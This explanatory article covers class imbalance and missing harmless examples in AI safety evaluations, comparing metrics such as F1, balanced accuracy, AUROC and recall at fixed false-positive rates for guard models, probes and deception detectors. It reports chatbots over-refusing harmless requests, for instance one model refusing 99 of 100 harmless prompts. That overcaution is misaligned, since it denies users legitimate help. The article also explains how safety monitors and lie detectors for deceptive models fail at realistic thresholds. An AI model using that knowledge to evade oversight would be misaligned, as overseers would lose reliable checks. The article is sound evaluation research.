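# Missing negative examples and class imbalance in AI safety evaluations

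## What negative examples do in a safety test

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system does something dangerous, or whether a tool for catching danger works. Many consist of yes-or-no questions about individual cases, such as "Is this request harmful?" or "Is this answer a lie?" A positive example is a case where the right answer is "yes", and a negative example is one where it is "no". A request for help with a poisoning is a positive example in a test for harmful requests, since "positive" doesn't imply approval. Many safety tests contain few or no negative examples, so a tool that answers "yes" to everything can score very well on them.

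Suppose a developer tests a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, that is meant to flag harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. It flags 97 of 100 harmful requests. A colleague then adds 100 harmless requests, and the classifier flags 60 of those too. The first result was accurate, but it could have come from a tool that recognises harm or from one that flags nearly everything. A program that flags every input would have scored 100 on the original test.

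### The table of outcomes

Two hundred requests and two possible answers give four kinds of outcome:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (positive) | 97 true positives | 3 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless (negative) | 60 false positives | 40 true negatives | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 97 out of 100, or 97%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The true negative rate, or specificity, is one minus the false positive rate, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 97 out of 157, or about 62%. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are positive. It is 50% in this test set because the colleague happened to add 100 harmless requests and not 1,000.

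The developer's original test filled in only the top row, which is enough to calculate recall. The false positive rate depends only on the second row. Precision depends on both rows, so it changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. Summary scores such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, are calculated from the same cells.

Real guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, produce tables like this one. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran two of them on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, 100 harmless requests from a collection chosen to trigger false alarms, and 100 ordinary harmless requests.

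| Guard model | Harmful requests blocked | Difficult harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

WildGuard does much better than Llama Guard 3 on the harmful requests alone. But when the block rate on difficult harmless requests is subtracted, Llama Guard 3 leads by 71 percentage points to 22. With ordinary harmless requests instead, WildGuard is slightly ahead again, at 87 points to 80. The paper describes the difficult set as a worst case, not an estimate of how a deployed guard would behave, so blocking 78% of it doesn't make WildGuard useless. Still, results on harmful requests alone aren't enough to choose between the two products.

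### Positives and negatives in four kinds of test

The same table fits tests that look quite different from one another.

| Kind of test | Positive example | Negative example | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm classifier | Harmful request or response | Harmless request or response | Harmless text that the classifier flags |
| Refusal test | Harmful request | Harmless request | Over-refusal: the model refuses a harmless request |
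| Deception detector | Deceptive response | Truthful response | Truthful response that the detector flags |
| Feature explanation | Text that activates the feature | Text that does not activate it | Text on which the explanation wrongly predicts activation |

In a refusal test the chatbot itself plays the part of the classifier, and refusing counts as flagging.

Deception detectors include probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training schemes that use a lie detector to decide how to treat a model's answers. In one variant, a truthful answer that the detector flags gets the same penalty as a detected lie, so false positives distort the data the model learns from. Negative examples are also harder to get for deception, because someone has to establish that the model was being honest.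 Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Researchers who study the inside of a language model find units, such as single neurons, that become active on some texts and not others, and write a short description of what activates each one. These descriptions are called feature explanations. To test one, researchers can ask a person or another model to use it to predict which texts will activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to legal citations and the description is "formal English". The description fits every text that activates the unit, so only formal English texts without legal citations will show that it is too broad.

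### No negatives

If a test has no harmless cases, the false positive rate is zero divided by zero, so the test can't measure it.

Some well-known test sets leave out harmless prompts by design. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that AdvBench, which researchers often use to measure refusal, contains only harmful instructions. The same study also uses OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. A harmful-only set is not flawed in itself, but reporting its results alone as a measure of safety is a problem.

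In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In plain text, three of the models refused at least 92 of the harmful requests and at most 16 of the harmless ones. The researchers then put the same requests into a disguised text format. All four models now refused between 91 and 99 of the harmful requests, so they would score nearly the same on a test with only harmful requests. But their refusals of harmless requests ranged from 30 to 99. The model that refused the most harmful requests, 99, also refused 99 of the harmless ones, so it was no longer distinguishing between the two.

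That experiment used small models and an unusual input format, but the tendency also appears on a broader test. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between models' safety scores and their rates of refusing harmless borderline questions. Models from the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. The correlation doesn't show that caution about harmful requests causes refusals of harmless ones, but it does mean that ranking models by how often they refuse harmful requests will partly rank them by how readily they refuse anything.

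Published defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model reads, do not always come with a usable false positive rate. Of the six that *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared, three had one, two had none, and the figures for the sixth described its attack software.

### Too few negatives

A handful of harmless cases gives a false positive rate, but with a wide margin of error. Suppose the colleague in the opening example had added 10 harmless requests and the classifier had flagged 6. The estimate would still be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, would run from 26% to 88%. With 60 flags out of 100, it would run from about 50% to 70%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in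 which 75 out of 150 leaves a range of 41.7% to 58.3%, and notes that commonly used sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items.

A result of no false positives deserves particular suspicion, because the true rate could still be high if the test included few harmless requests. If a classifier flags none of 30 harmless requests, its true false positive rate *p* could still be as high as about 11.6%. At that rate, 30 clean passes in a row would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, since (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.025. With 100 clean passes the upper limit drops to 3.6%, and with 1,000 to about 0.4%. Samples of 30 are realistic: *Localizing Safety Alignment* kept at most 30 prompts per condition for its main comparisons, and some of its harmless subsets were smaller, though it also built a larger validation set with 100 prompts of each kind.

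The compute needed to test negative examples is a poor excuse for their shortage. Beyer and colleagues point out that testing a harmless prompt takes a single answer from the model, whereas one standard automated attack, at its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt.

These intervals also assume that future harmless requests will resemble the ones in the test set, and often they won't.

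### Negatives that are too easy

A test on a thousand arithmetic problems would give a very precise false positive rate, but only for arithmetic problems. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its harm classifier correctly passed an average of 98.6% to 98.9% of prompts from seven general benchmarks, depending on the underlying model. It passed every school mathematics prompt. That result is useful, since a guard that blocked mathematics homework would be unusable. But a crude filter that looked for alarming words would do about as well, because school mathematics contains so few of them. For most of the models, the classifier scored lowest on a set of general instructions, where it passed 93.9% to 97.1%.

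The remedy is the hard negative, a negative example that resembles a positive one in wording, topic or format. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes an early and influential set of 250 for refusal tests. These are safe prompts that borrow the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's chatbot Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them under its original default instructions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) generated a "benign mirror" for every subcategory of harm, which keeps the topic and the worrying vocabulary and changes only the intent or the framing.

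The rate of false alarms depends on which harmless prompts a test uses. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) produced refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest's safe prompts, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points from the unprotected model's 12%. Results also vary between types of hard negatives. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector on several kinds of harmless input, and the detector wrongly flagged 7% of role-play prompts but 18% of prompts with safety-related wording.

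A false positive rate depends on both the detector and the set of negatives used to test it. For example, *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models, found that Google's ShieldGemma guards wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. But in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), ShieldGemma wrongly blocked only 1.3% of harmless clinical questions.

Some hard negatives may not be negative. Beyer and colleagues object to an OR-Bench prompt that asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt to learn the warning signs. A guard that blocks it may have made a mistake or followed its developer's rules. They prefer cases like XSTest's question about stabbing a balloon, which can mislead a model but not a person. The objection also applies to WildGuard's 78 blocks, some of which may be defensible, because the difficult requests in that comparison came from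 OR-Bench. One set of hard negatives also cannot substitute for all the others. In *SSP-Bench*, models' results on its own borderline questions correlated weakly and negatively with their results on XSTest.

### Why positives pile up

Negative examples are missing partly because of where the data comes from. Much of it began with red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and logs of these attacks consist of positive examples. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that broad safety testing emerged as a theme in 2022, with large red-teaming collections from Anthropic among the first. Of the 59 reviewed datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 drew wholly or partly on earlier ones. A dataset sampled from a source that lacks negative examples will lack them too, unless someone adds them.

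The other common starting point is a list of harms. An author lists categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and writes prompts for each. Every prompt is a positive because no category covers harmless requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of 210 safety benchmarks test only known risks defined in advance. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious-code prompts and observes that the best-covered categories are the ones easiest to draw from public reference lists of threats. Its six recommendations for future sets don't include adding harmless counterparts. These findings don't prove that starting from a list of harms causes the imbalance, but it probably contributes.

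Researchers also feel that a harmless case needs no test. Zhang and colleagues write that encoded-attack tests leave out harmless prompts "because on an attack benchmark there is no attack to measure there". The consequences of the two errors probably reinforce this habit, since a chatbot that helps with a crime makes the news, while a nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses just looks elsewhere.

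### When the positives are missing

A test made only of harmless cases has the opposite defect. It gives full marks to a detector that never fires, because that detector has a false positive rate of zero. XSTest therefore includes 200 unsafe prompts alongside its 250 safe ones. Most were made by changing a few words in a safe prompt, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Mistral-7B, a small open model, fully refused only 2 of the safe prompts when it ran without protective instructions, the best result of any system tested, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

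Commercial tools can also err toward permissiveness. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation service produced almost no false alarms on harmless clinical questions, but it blocked only 46% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98%.

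## How common scores change with the mix of positives and negatives

Even when a test set has both harmful and harmless cases, researchers usually reduce the four cells of the outcome table to one number. Some common scores rise when a researcher adds harmful cases to the test, even though the detector hasn't changed. Others stay the same, but they can't be calculated if the test has no harmless cases.

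### The formulas

TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| Score | Formula | Depends on prevalence? | Value with no negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | Yes | Same as recall |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Yes | 1, if the detector flags anything |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Yes | 2 × recall / (1 + recall) |
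| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | No | Undefined |
| AUROC | P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻) | No | Undefined |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision averaged over recall from 0 to 1 | Yes | 1 for any detector |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. If *p* is the prevalence, accuracy equals *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × true negative rate. On a test with 90% positives, the true positive rate therefore counts nine times as much as the true negative rate. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, whatever the mix.

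The two area scores apply to detectors that give each case a number, such as a probability of harm, rather than a yes or no. A developer picks a threshold and flags every case above it. A lower threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged at each threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives it in this form, counting a tie as half a win. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead.

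On a test with only harmful examples, any detector that flags at least one example gets perfect precision and a perfect area under the precision-recall curve. Calculating balanced accuracy or AUROC on the same test requires dividing by zero, so a researcher who tries will notice that something is missing.

### One detector, four mixes

Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. In a test of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it flags 90 harmful requests and 180 harmless ones. Its precision is 90/270, or 0.33, and its F1 is 180/(180 + 180 + 10), or 0.49. The table shows its precision and F1 for other mixes, along with the F1 of a rule that flags everything.

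| Positives in the test | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The same detector has an F1 of 0.94 or 0.08 depending on the prevalence of positives in the test. An F1 score therefore means little without the prevalence, and F1 scores from tests with different mixes of positives and negatives aren't comparable.

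When 90% of test cases are positive, the detector has an F1 of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.89, while a rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. The rule that flags everything has a higher F1 than this detector whenever positives make up more than 87.5% of the test. When 1% of cases are positive, a rule that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while the detector is 80% accurate.

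Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 as the mix changes, and it is 0.50 for a rule that always predicts the same class. This makes it a better summary of the detector, but an incomplete one, because it is still 0.85 when only 1% of cases are positive and about 96% of the alarms are false. In tests of feature explanations, this can make it a worse guide than F1.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between the true and predicted labels, uses all four cells, but it too changes with the mix. For this detector it falls from 0.70 at 50% positives to 0.17 at 1%.

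F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. In the test with 90% harmful requests, the detector's F1 is 0.94. If harmless requests counted as the positives, the same answers would give an F1 of 0.59. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, and cite researchers who used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant.

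### Why flagging everything does well on F1

A rule that flags everything misses nothing, so FN is zero. In a test of *n* cases it has *pn* true positives and (1 − *p*)*n* false positives. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 = 2*pn* / (2*pn* + (1 − *p*)*n*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

A detector that flags every case gets an F1 of two-thirds on an evenly split test, and 1 on a test with no negatives. F1 is this high because its formula leaves out true negatives. Flagging a harmless case lowers F1, but correctly passing another thousand harmless cases doesn't raise it.

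Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information about which cases are positive maximises its expected F1 by flagging every case, however rare positives are. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of actual positives plus the number of flagged cases. If a test has *a* positives, making up a fraction *p* of all cases, and the classifier flags *c* cases at random, it catches *cp* positives on average. Its expected F1 is therefore 2*cp* / (*a* + *c*), which always rises with *c*. With 50 harmful requests out of 100, flagging 50 at random gives an average F1 of 0.50, and flagging all 100 gives 0.67.

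Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1. When a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold is half of the highest F1 the detector can reach, so tuning for F1 makes weaker detectors flag requests at a lower probability of harm. A detector that can reach an F1 of 0.90 should flag requests with at least a 45% chance of being harmful, while one that can reach only 0.60 should flag anything above 30%.

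### The R-Judge audit

The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can tell unsafe transcripts of AI agents at work from benign ones, and its headline score is F1. Of its 571 transcripts, 301 are unsafe and 270 benign, a prevalence of 52.7%, so always answering "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) ran R-Judge on models released in 2024 and 2025. Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57.

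OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the benign transcripts, the best result in the group, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the constant rule. Its balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies that it identified only about 55% of the unsafe transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recognised 4% of the benign transcripts, so it called nearly everything unsafe. Its published rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two models therefore look equally good at judging agent behaviour on F1, although o3-mini has a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and Llama-3.1-8B has 0.52.

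Wang and colleagues describe all five models below the baseline as able to tell safe from unsafe transcripts. This overstates the ability of Claude 3 Haiku, which its published rates place among the five. Its balanced accuracy was 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Mistral-Nemo is a better example of a model that can tell them apart but still scores below the baseline, with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 and an F1 of roughly 0.56.

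R-Judge also seemed to track general knowledge closely or hardly at all, depending on how the same answers were scored. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, and only 0.16 for specificity.

The constant rule's score of 0.690 depends only on the labels, so it would be the same for any group of models. The count of five is less certain, because the models are now old, each ran once, and the audit did not measure how much a second run would differ. Resampling the transcripts gave standard errors of at most 3 percentage points, so the 12-point gap between the constant rule and the best of the five is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.2-point gap between the constant rule and o3-mini could easily be. R-Judge is close to evenly split between safe and unsafe transcripts, so it is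 a mild case. The same rule would score 0.89 on a test with 80% unsafe transcripts.

### Why AUROC stays the same

AUROC is the proportion of positive-negative pairs that the detector ranks correctly. Adding more negatives of the same kind creates more pairs but doesn't change this proportion. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, a paper on inferring biological networks, demonstrates this by including every negative example in a test three times. The number of false positives at each threshold triples, but so does the total number of negatives, so the ROC curve stays the same while the precision-recall curve gets worse.

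Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same in simulations with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. They also showed that AUROC depends on how difficult the negatives are, even though it doesn't depend on how many there are. When they enlarged a real antibody dataset with copies of its lowest-scoring negative, AUROC went up because the copies added many easy comparisons.

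Safety datasets can accidentally make harmful and harmless prompts very easy to tell apart. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful prompts from AdvBench, the harmful-only collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The AdvBench prompts all ended in a full stop, while the Alpaca prompts almost never did. A rule based only on the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before testing anything else.

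### What AUROC can hide

AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. For example, two detectors might be tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Detector A gives its five highest scores to harmless requests and ranks everything else perfectly. Detector B gives its five lowest scores to harmful requests and ranks everything else perfectly. Each scores the harmful request higher in 95% of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so each has an AUROC of 0.95.

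Suppose the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests. Detector B catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. Detector A catches none, because any threshold low enough to flag a harmful request also flags five harmless ones.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures this difference directly. The researcher raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than a chosen share of the negatives, often 1%, and reports the share of positives it still flags. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), privacy researchers adopted the measure after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that attacks with good average accuracy could fail to identify a single person at realistic thresholds.

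Chegini and colleagues tested a safety classifier that reasons in words before it answers. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text, averaged over nine datasets. When the threshold was set to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe text. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at the same limit, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. This seems to happen because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong answers get near-certain scores as well as right ones, and a stricter threshold can't separate them. In one example, a model's estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

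Llorente-Saguer compared AUROC with recall at a 1% false positive rate for several detectors of harmful prompts. The probe scores in this table are averages over 12 small models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Probe trained to maximise AUROC | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Probe based on the difference between class averages | 0.975 | 0.706 |
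| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 |

Both measures put these detectors in the same order, but AUROC understates the differences between them. ShieldGemma's AUROC of 0.939 looks only slightly worse than the others, yet at this limit the detector would miss about 70% of harmful prompts.

The results still depend on which negatives are used. WildGuard is nearly perfect here, but it blocked 78 of the 100 difficult harmless requests that Zhang, Guan and colleagues gave it. Llorente-Saguer used 750 harmless prompts, two-thirds of them ordinary instructions, so the seven or eight that scored highest determine the threshold that meets the 1% limit on false positives.

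### How many negatives a low limit needs

A 1% limit on the false positive rate means little if the test set has few negatives. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves recall at a 1% false positive rate blank for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives, since a single false positive would exceed the limit.

Gao sets a stricter requirement. If a developer places the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent negatives, being 95% confident that the true false positive rate is no more than 5% requires 0.95^*m* to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 negatives. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent negatives to set the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao treated the monitor as having no valid threshold and did not count its lack of false alarms as a success.

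Gao's other experiments tested monitors that read a model's activations. One had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positives with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another predicted whether an agent would follow an attacker's planted instructions. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with its threshold set the same way, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

That zero exaggerates how misleading the AUROC was on its own, because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but applied the false-alarm limit to whole cases of ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of safe attempts would raise at least one in 40% of cases with ten safe attempts. The threshold therefore had to be much stricter than a 5% limit per attempt would require. Gao had also planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the evidence insufficient.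 Other thresholds in the same experiment were too lenient. Two monitors that Gao had set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new data.

### AUROC or the precision-recall curve?

Many researchers recommend replacing AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) support this with a simulation in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, one of their classifiers caught 500 positives and produced 160 false positives. With 10,000 negatives, it produced 1,600 false positives. Precision fell from about three-quarters to about a quarter, but the ROC curve looked the same. They also built two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, although one ranked far more positives near the top, and this difference was visible in the precision-recall curves.

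A gene-finding tool tested on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives had a respectable AUROC of 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.054. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because a large number of false positives can still be a small share of the negatives.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the AUROC isn't inflated, because it describes the detector alone, while the precision-recall curve also reflects one particular mix of positives and negatives. Anyone who knows the prevalence can still calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve. The precision-recall area is hard to compare between tests because a detector that guesses at random scores about the prevalence, which is 0.008 in the gene example and would be 0.90 on a safety test with 90% harmful prompts. Subtracting that baseline or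 dividing by it doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of the mix also depends on the shape of the detector's curve. For the two classifiers with equal AUROCs, Richardson and colleagues recommend measuring the area under only the part of the ROC curve with low false positive rates, for example up to 10%. This area differs between the classifiers and doesn't change with the mix.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out exactly how the two areas differ. Set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and note the false positive rate there. Then

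AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of (false positive rate / share of all cases flagged).

Few cases lie above a high threshold, so dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. For example, detectors A and B have equal AUROCs on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but their precision-recall areas are about 0.85 and 0.97. A's area is lower because its mistakes are at the top of the ranking, not because of class imbalance.

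McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how serious each kind of error is. They prefer AUROC when this is unknown or when misses are especially serious, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are more serious. They also warn that choosing a model by its precision-recall area can be unfair when positives are much rarer in one group than in another, because it tends to favour improvements for the group where they are common. Their simulations showed this clearly, but results on real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence. For a guard model, the groups could be languages, with harmful requests rarer in some than in others.

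They also looked into how the preference for the area under the precision-recall curve had spread. They found 424 papers claiming that this area is the better score under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. In the 2006 paper that was usually cited, Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but they don't claim that the area under it is the better score.

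In many comparisons, the choice between the two areas doesn't change which detector ranks higher. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the rankings can differ only when the detectors' curves cross. It also notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and the imbalance is strong.

McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area, but Saito and Rehmsmeier are also right that a reader who sees an AUROC of 0.886 may expect a far more useful tool than the one they tested. Advice based on how much harm each kind of error does is difficult to apply to safety monitors, because a missed attack is very harmful but harmless cases are so numerous that only a high threshold is practical. Recall at a fixed false positive rate suits these monitors better than AUROC or the precision-recall area, since it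 doesn't change with the mix of positives and negatives and describes a threshold that an operator might use. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting it beside AUROC, at the lowest false positive rate that the harmless data can support, with a description of that data. An operator who knows how common positives are in real use can then calculate the expected precision.

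## Harm classifiers and guard models

Developers need harmless examples to train a guard model, set its threshold, and test it. If the examples used for training or setting the threshold are missing or unrepresentative, the guard can flag too much harmless content.

### From text to a flag

Llama Guard, which Meta builds from its Llama language models, outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word. In ordinary use it outputs whichever word is more probable, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Other guards score each kind of harm separately. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers that run on an ordinary processor. Each classifier scores a prompt in seven categories, such as self-harm and hate speech, and blocks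 the prompt if any score exceeds 0.5.

Probes take much less computation to run because they reuse calculations the chatbot has already done. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. A probe computes numbers from the model's activations at each token (a word or part of a word) and combines them into one score between 0 and 1.

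Some systems apply two thresholds to a classifier's score. They pass prompts that score below the lower threshold, flag those that score above the upper one, and send the rest to a slower language model to classify. When Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first classifier and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, the error rate was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

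A guard for AI agents works the same way, except that it reads a transcript of the agent's actions and tool results.

### How the training mix shifts a guard

A classifier learns from its training examples how common harm is, as well as what harm looks like. For an ideal classifier,

odds that a text is harmful = likelihood ratio × (number of harmful examples / number of harmless examples).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a text occurs among harmful examples than among harmless ones. A score of 0.5 means even odds. If half the training examples are harmful, a text scores 0.5 when it is equally common in both groups. If 7.2% are harmful, there are about 13 harmless examples for each harmful one, so a text must be about 13 times as common among the harmful examples to score 0.5. With no harmless examples, the odds are infinite for every text, and the classifier can fit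 its training data perfectly by always answering "harmful".

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested two training mixes on real data. They adapted Llama Guard 3 to the language of Taiwan, where it missed local slang and hostile remarks phrased as casual questions. Their main version learned from 16,267 prompts, of which 7.2% were unsafe, roughly the share in a published sample of real chatbot conversations. They also trained versions on balanced data, with and without unsafe prompts that a language model had written. The test had 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

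| Version | Training prompts | Unsafe prompts caught (of 133) | Safe prompts flagged (of 532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unadapted | – | 75 | 14 |
| Natural mix | 16,267 | 125 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 128 | 5 |
| Balanced, no machine-written prompts | 1,078 | 130 | 9 |

The natural mix gave a precision of 0.992 and a recall of 0.940, against 0.962 for both in the larger balanced version. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but it amounts to four fewer false alarms and three more misses. The natural mix also contained about 15,100 safe prompts, 13 times as many as the balanced one, so the greater number and variety of safe examples could explain the result just as well as the ratio. Adapting the guard to Taiwan made far more difference than the choice of mix.

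The safe prompts were also fairly mild, because Chu and colleagues drew them from text that automated tools had rated low in toxicity. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard still flagged 21 of them in its strict mode, and 18 of those were about politics. One asked for a neutral speech on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

An experiment by Cruz Filho and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the ratio of harmful to harmless examples because the training data stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on 75,022 prompts, with and without extra weight on the harmful examples in each category, which has much the same effect as adding copies of those examples. With the extra weight, the network caught 48.7% of harmful prompts, up from 26.0%, and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, up from 9.0%. These changes are large, but they come from only one network and one random seed.

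Keeping the weighting was reasonable, given how much harm the unweighted network missed. The natural proportions worked well in Taiwan partly because the guard model still caught 94% of unsafe prompts. A weaker classifier trained on mostly harmless text may learn to label everything safe.

### Choosing a threshold without harmless examples

A developer who wants to balance misses against false alarms can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the two:

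loss = (*a* × miss rate + *b* × false positive rate) / (*a* + *b*).

The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the guard lets through. If the tuning data has no harmless prompts, only the miss rate can be measured, and the best threshold by that measure is the lowest one available, which flags everything.

Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of *a* = 5 and false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of *b* = 50. A lower threshold that adds one percentage point of these false alarms is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more than ten percentage points of misses. In their overall test score, they gave hard negatives, here harmless questions about computer security, a weight of 2 because they considered an occasional false alarm on such questions acceptable.

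These weights strongly affect error rates. With *a* = 1, the value in an earlier version of the work, the probe design eventually selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With *a* = 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%, while false alarms on short security questions rose from 2.0% to 6.7%.

Cruz Filho and colleagues used 6,361 prompts in four sets for their evaluation, and the 1,585 prompts set aside for development were all harmful. They recognised that tuning on this set would lower the thresholds and cause more false alarms, which would go undetected because the set had no harmless prompts, so they left every threshold at 0.5. They didn't test how far tuning would have lowered the thresholds. The thresholds might have stayed above zero, because the main score penalises a classifier for assigning a harmful prompt to the wrong category.

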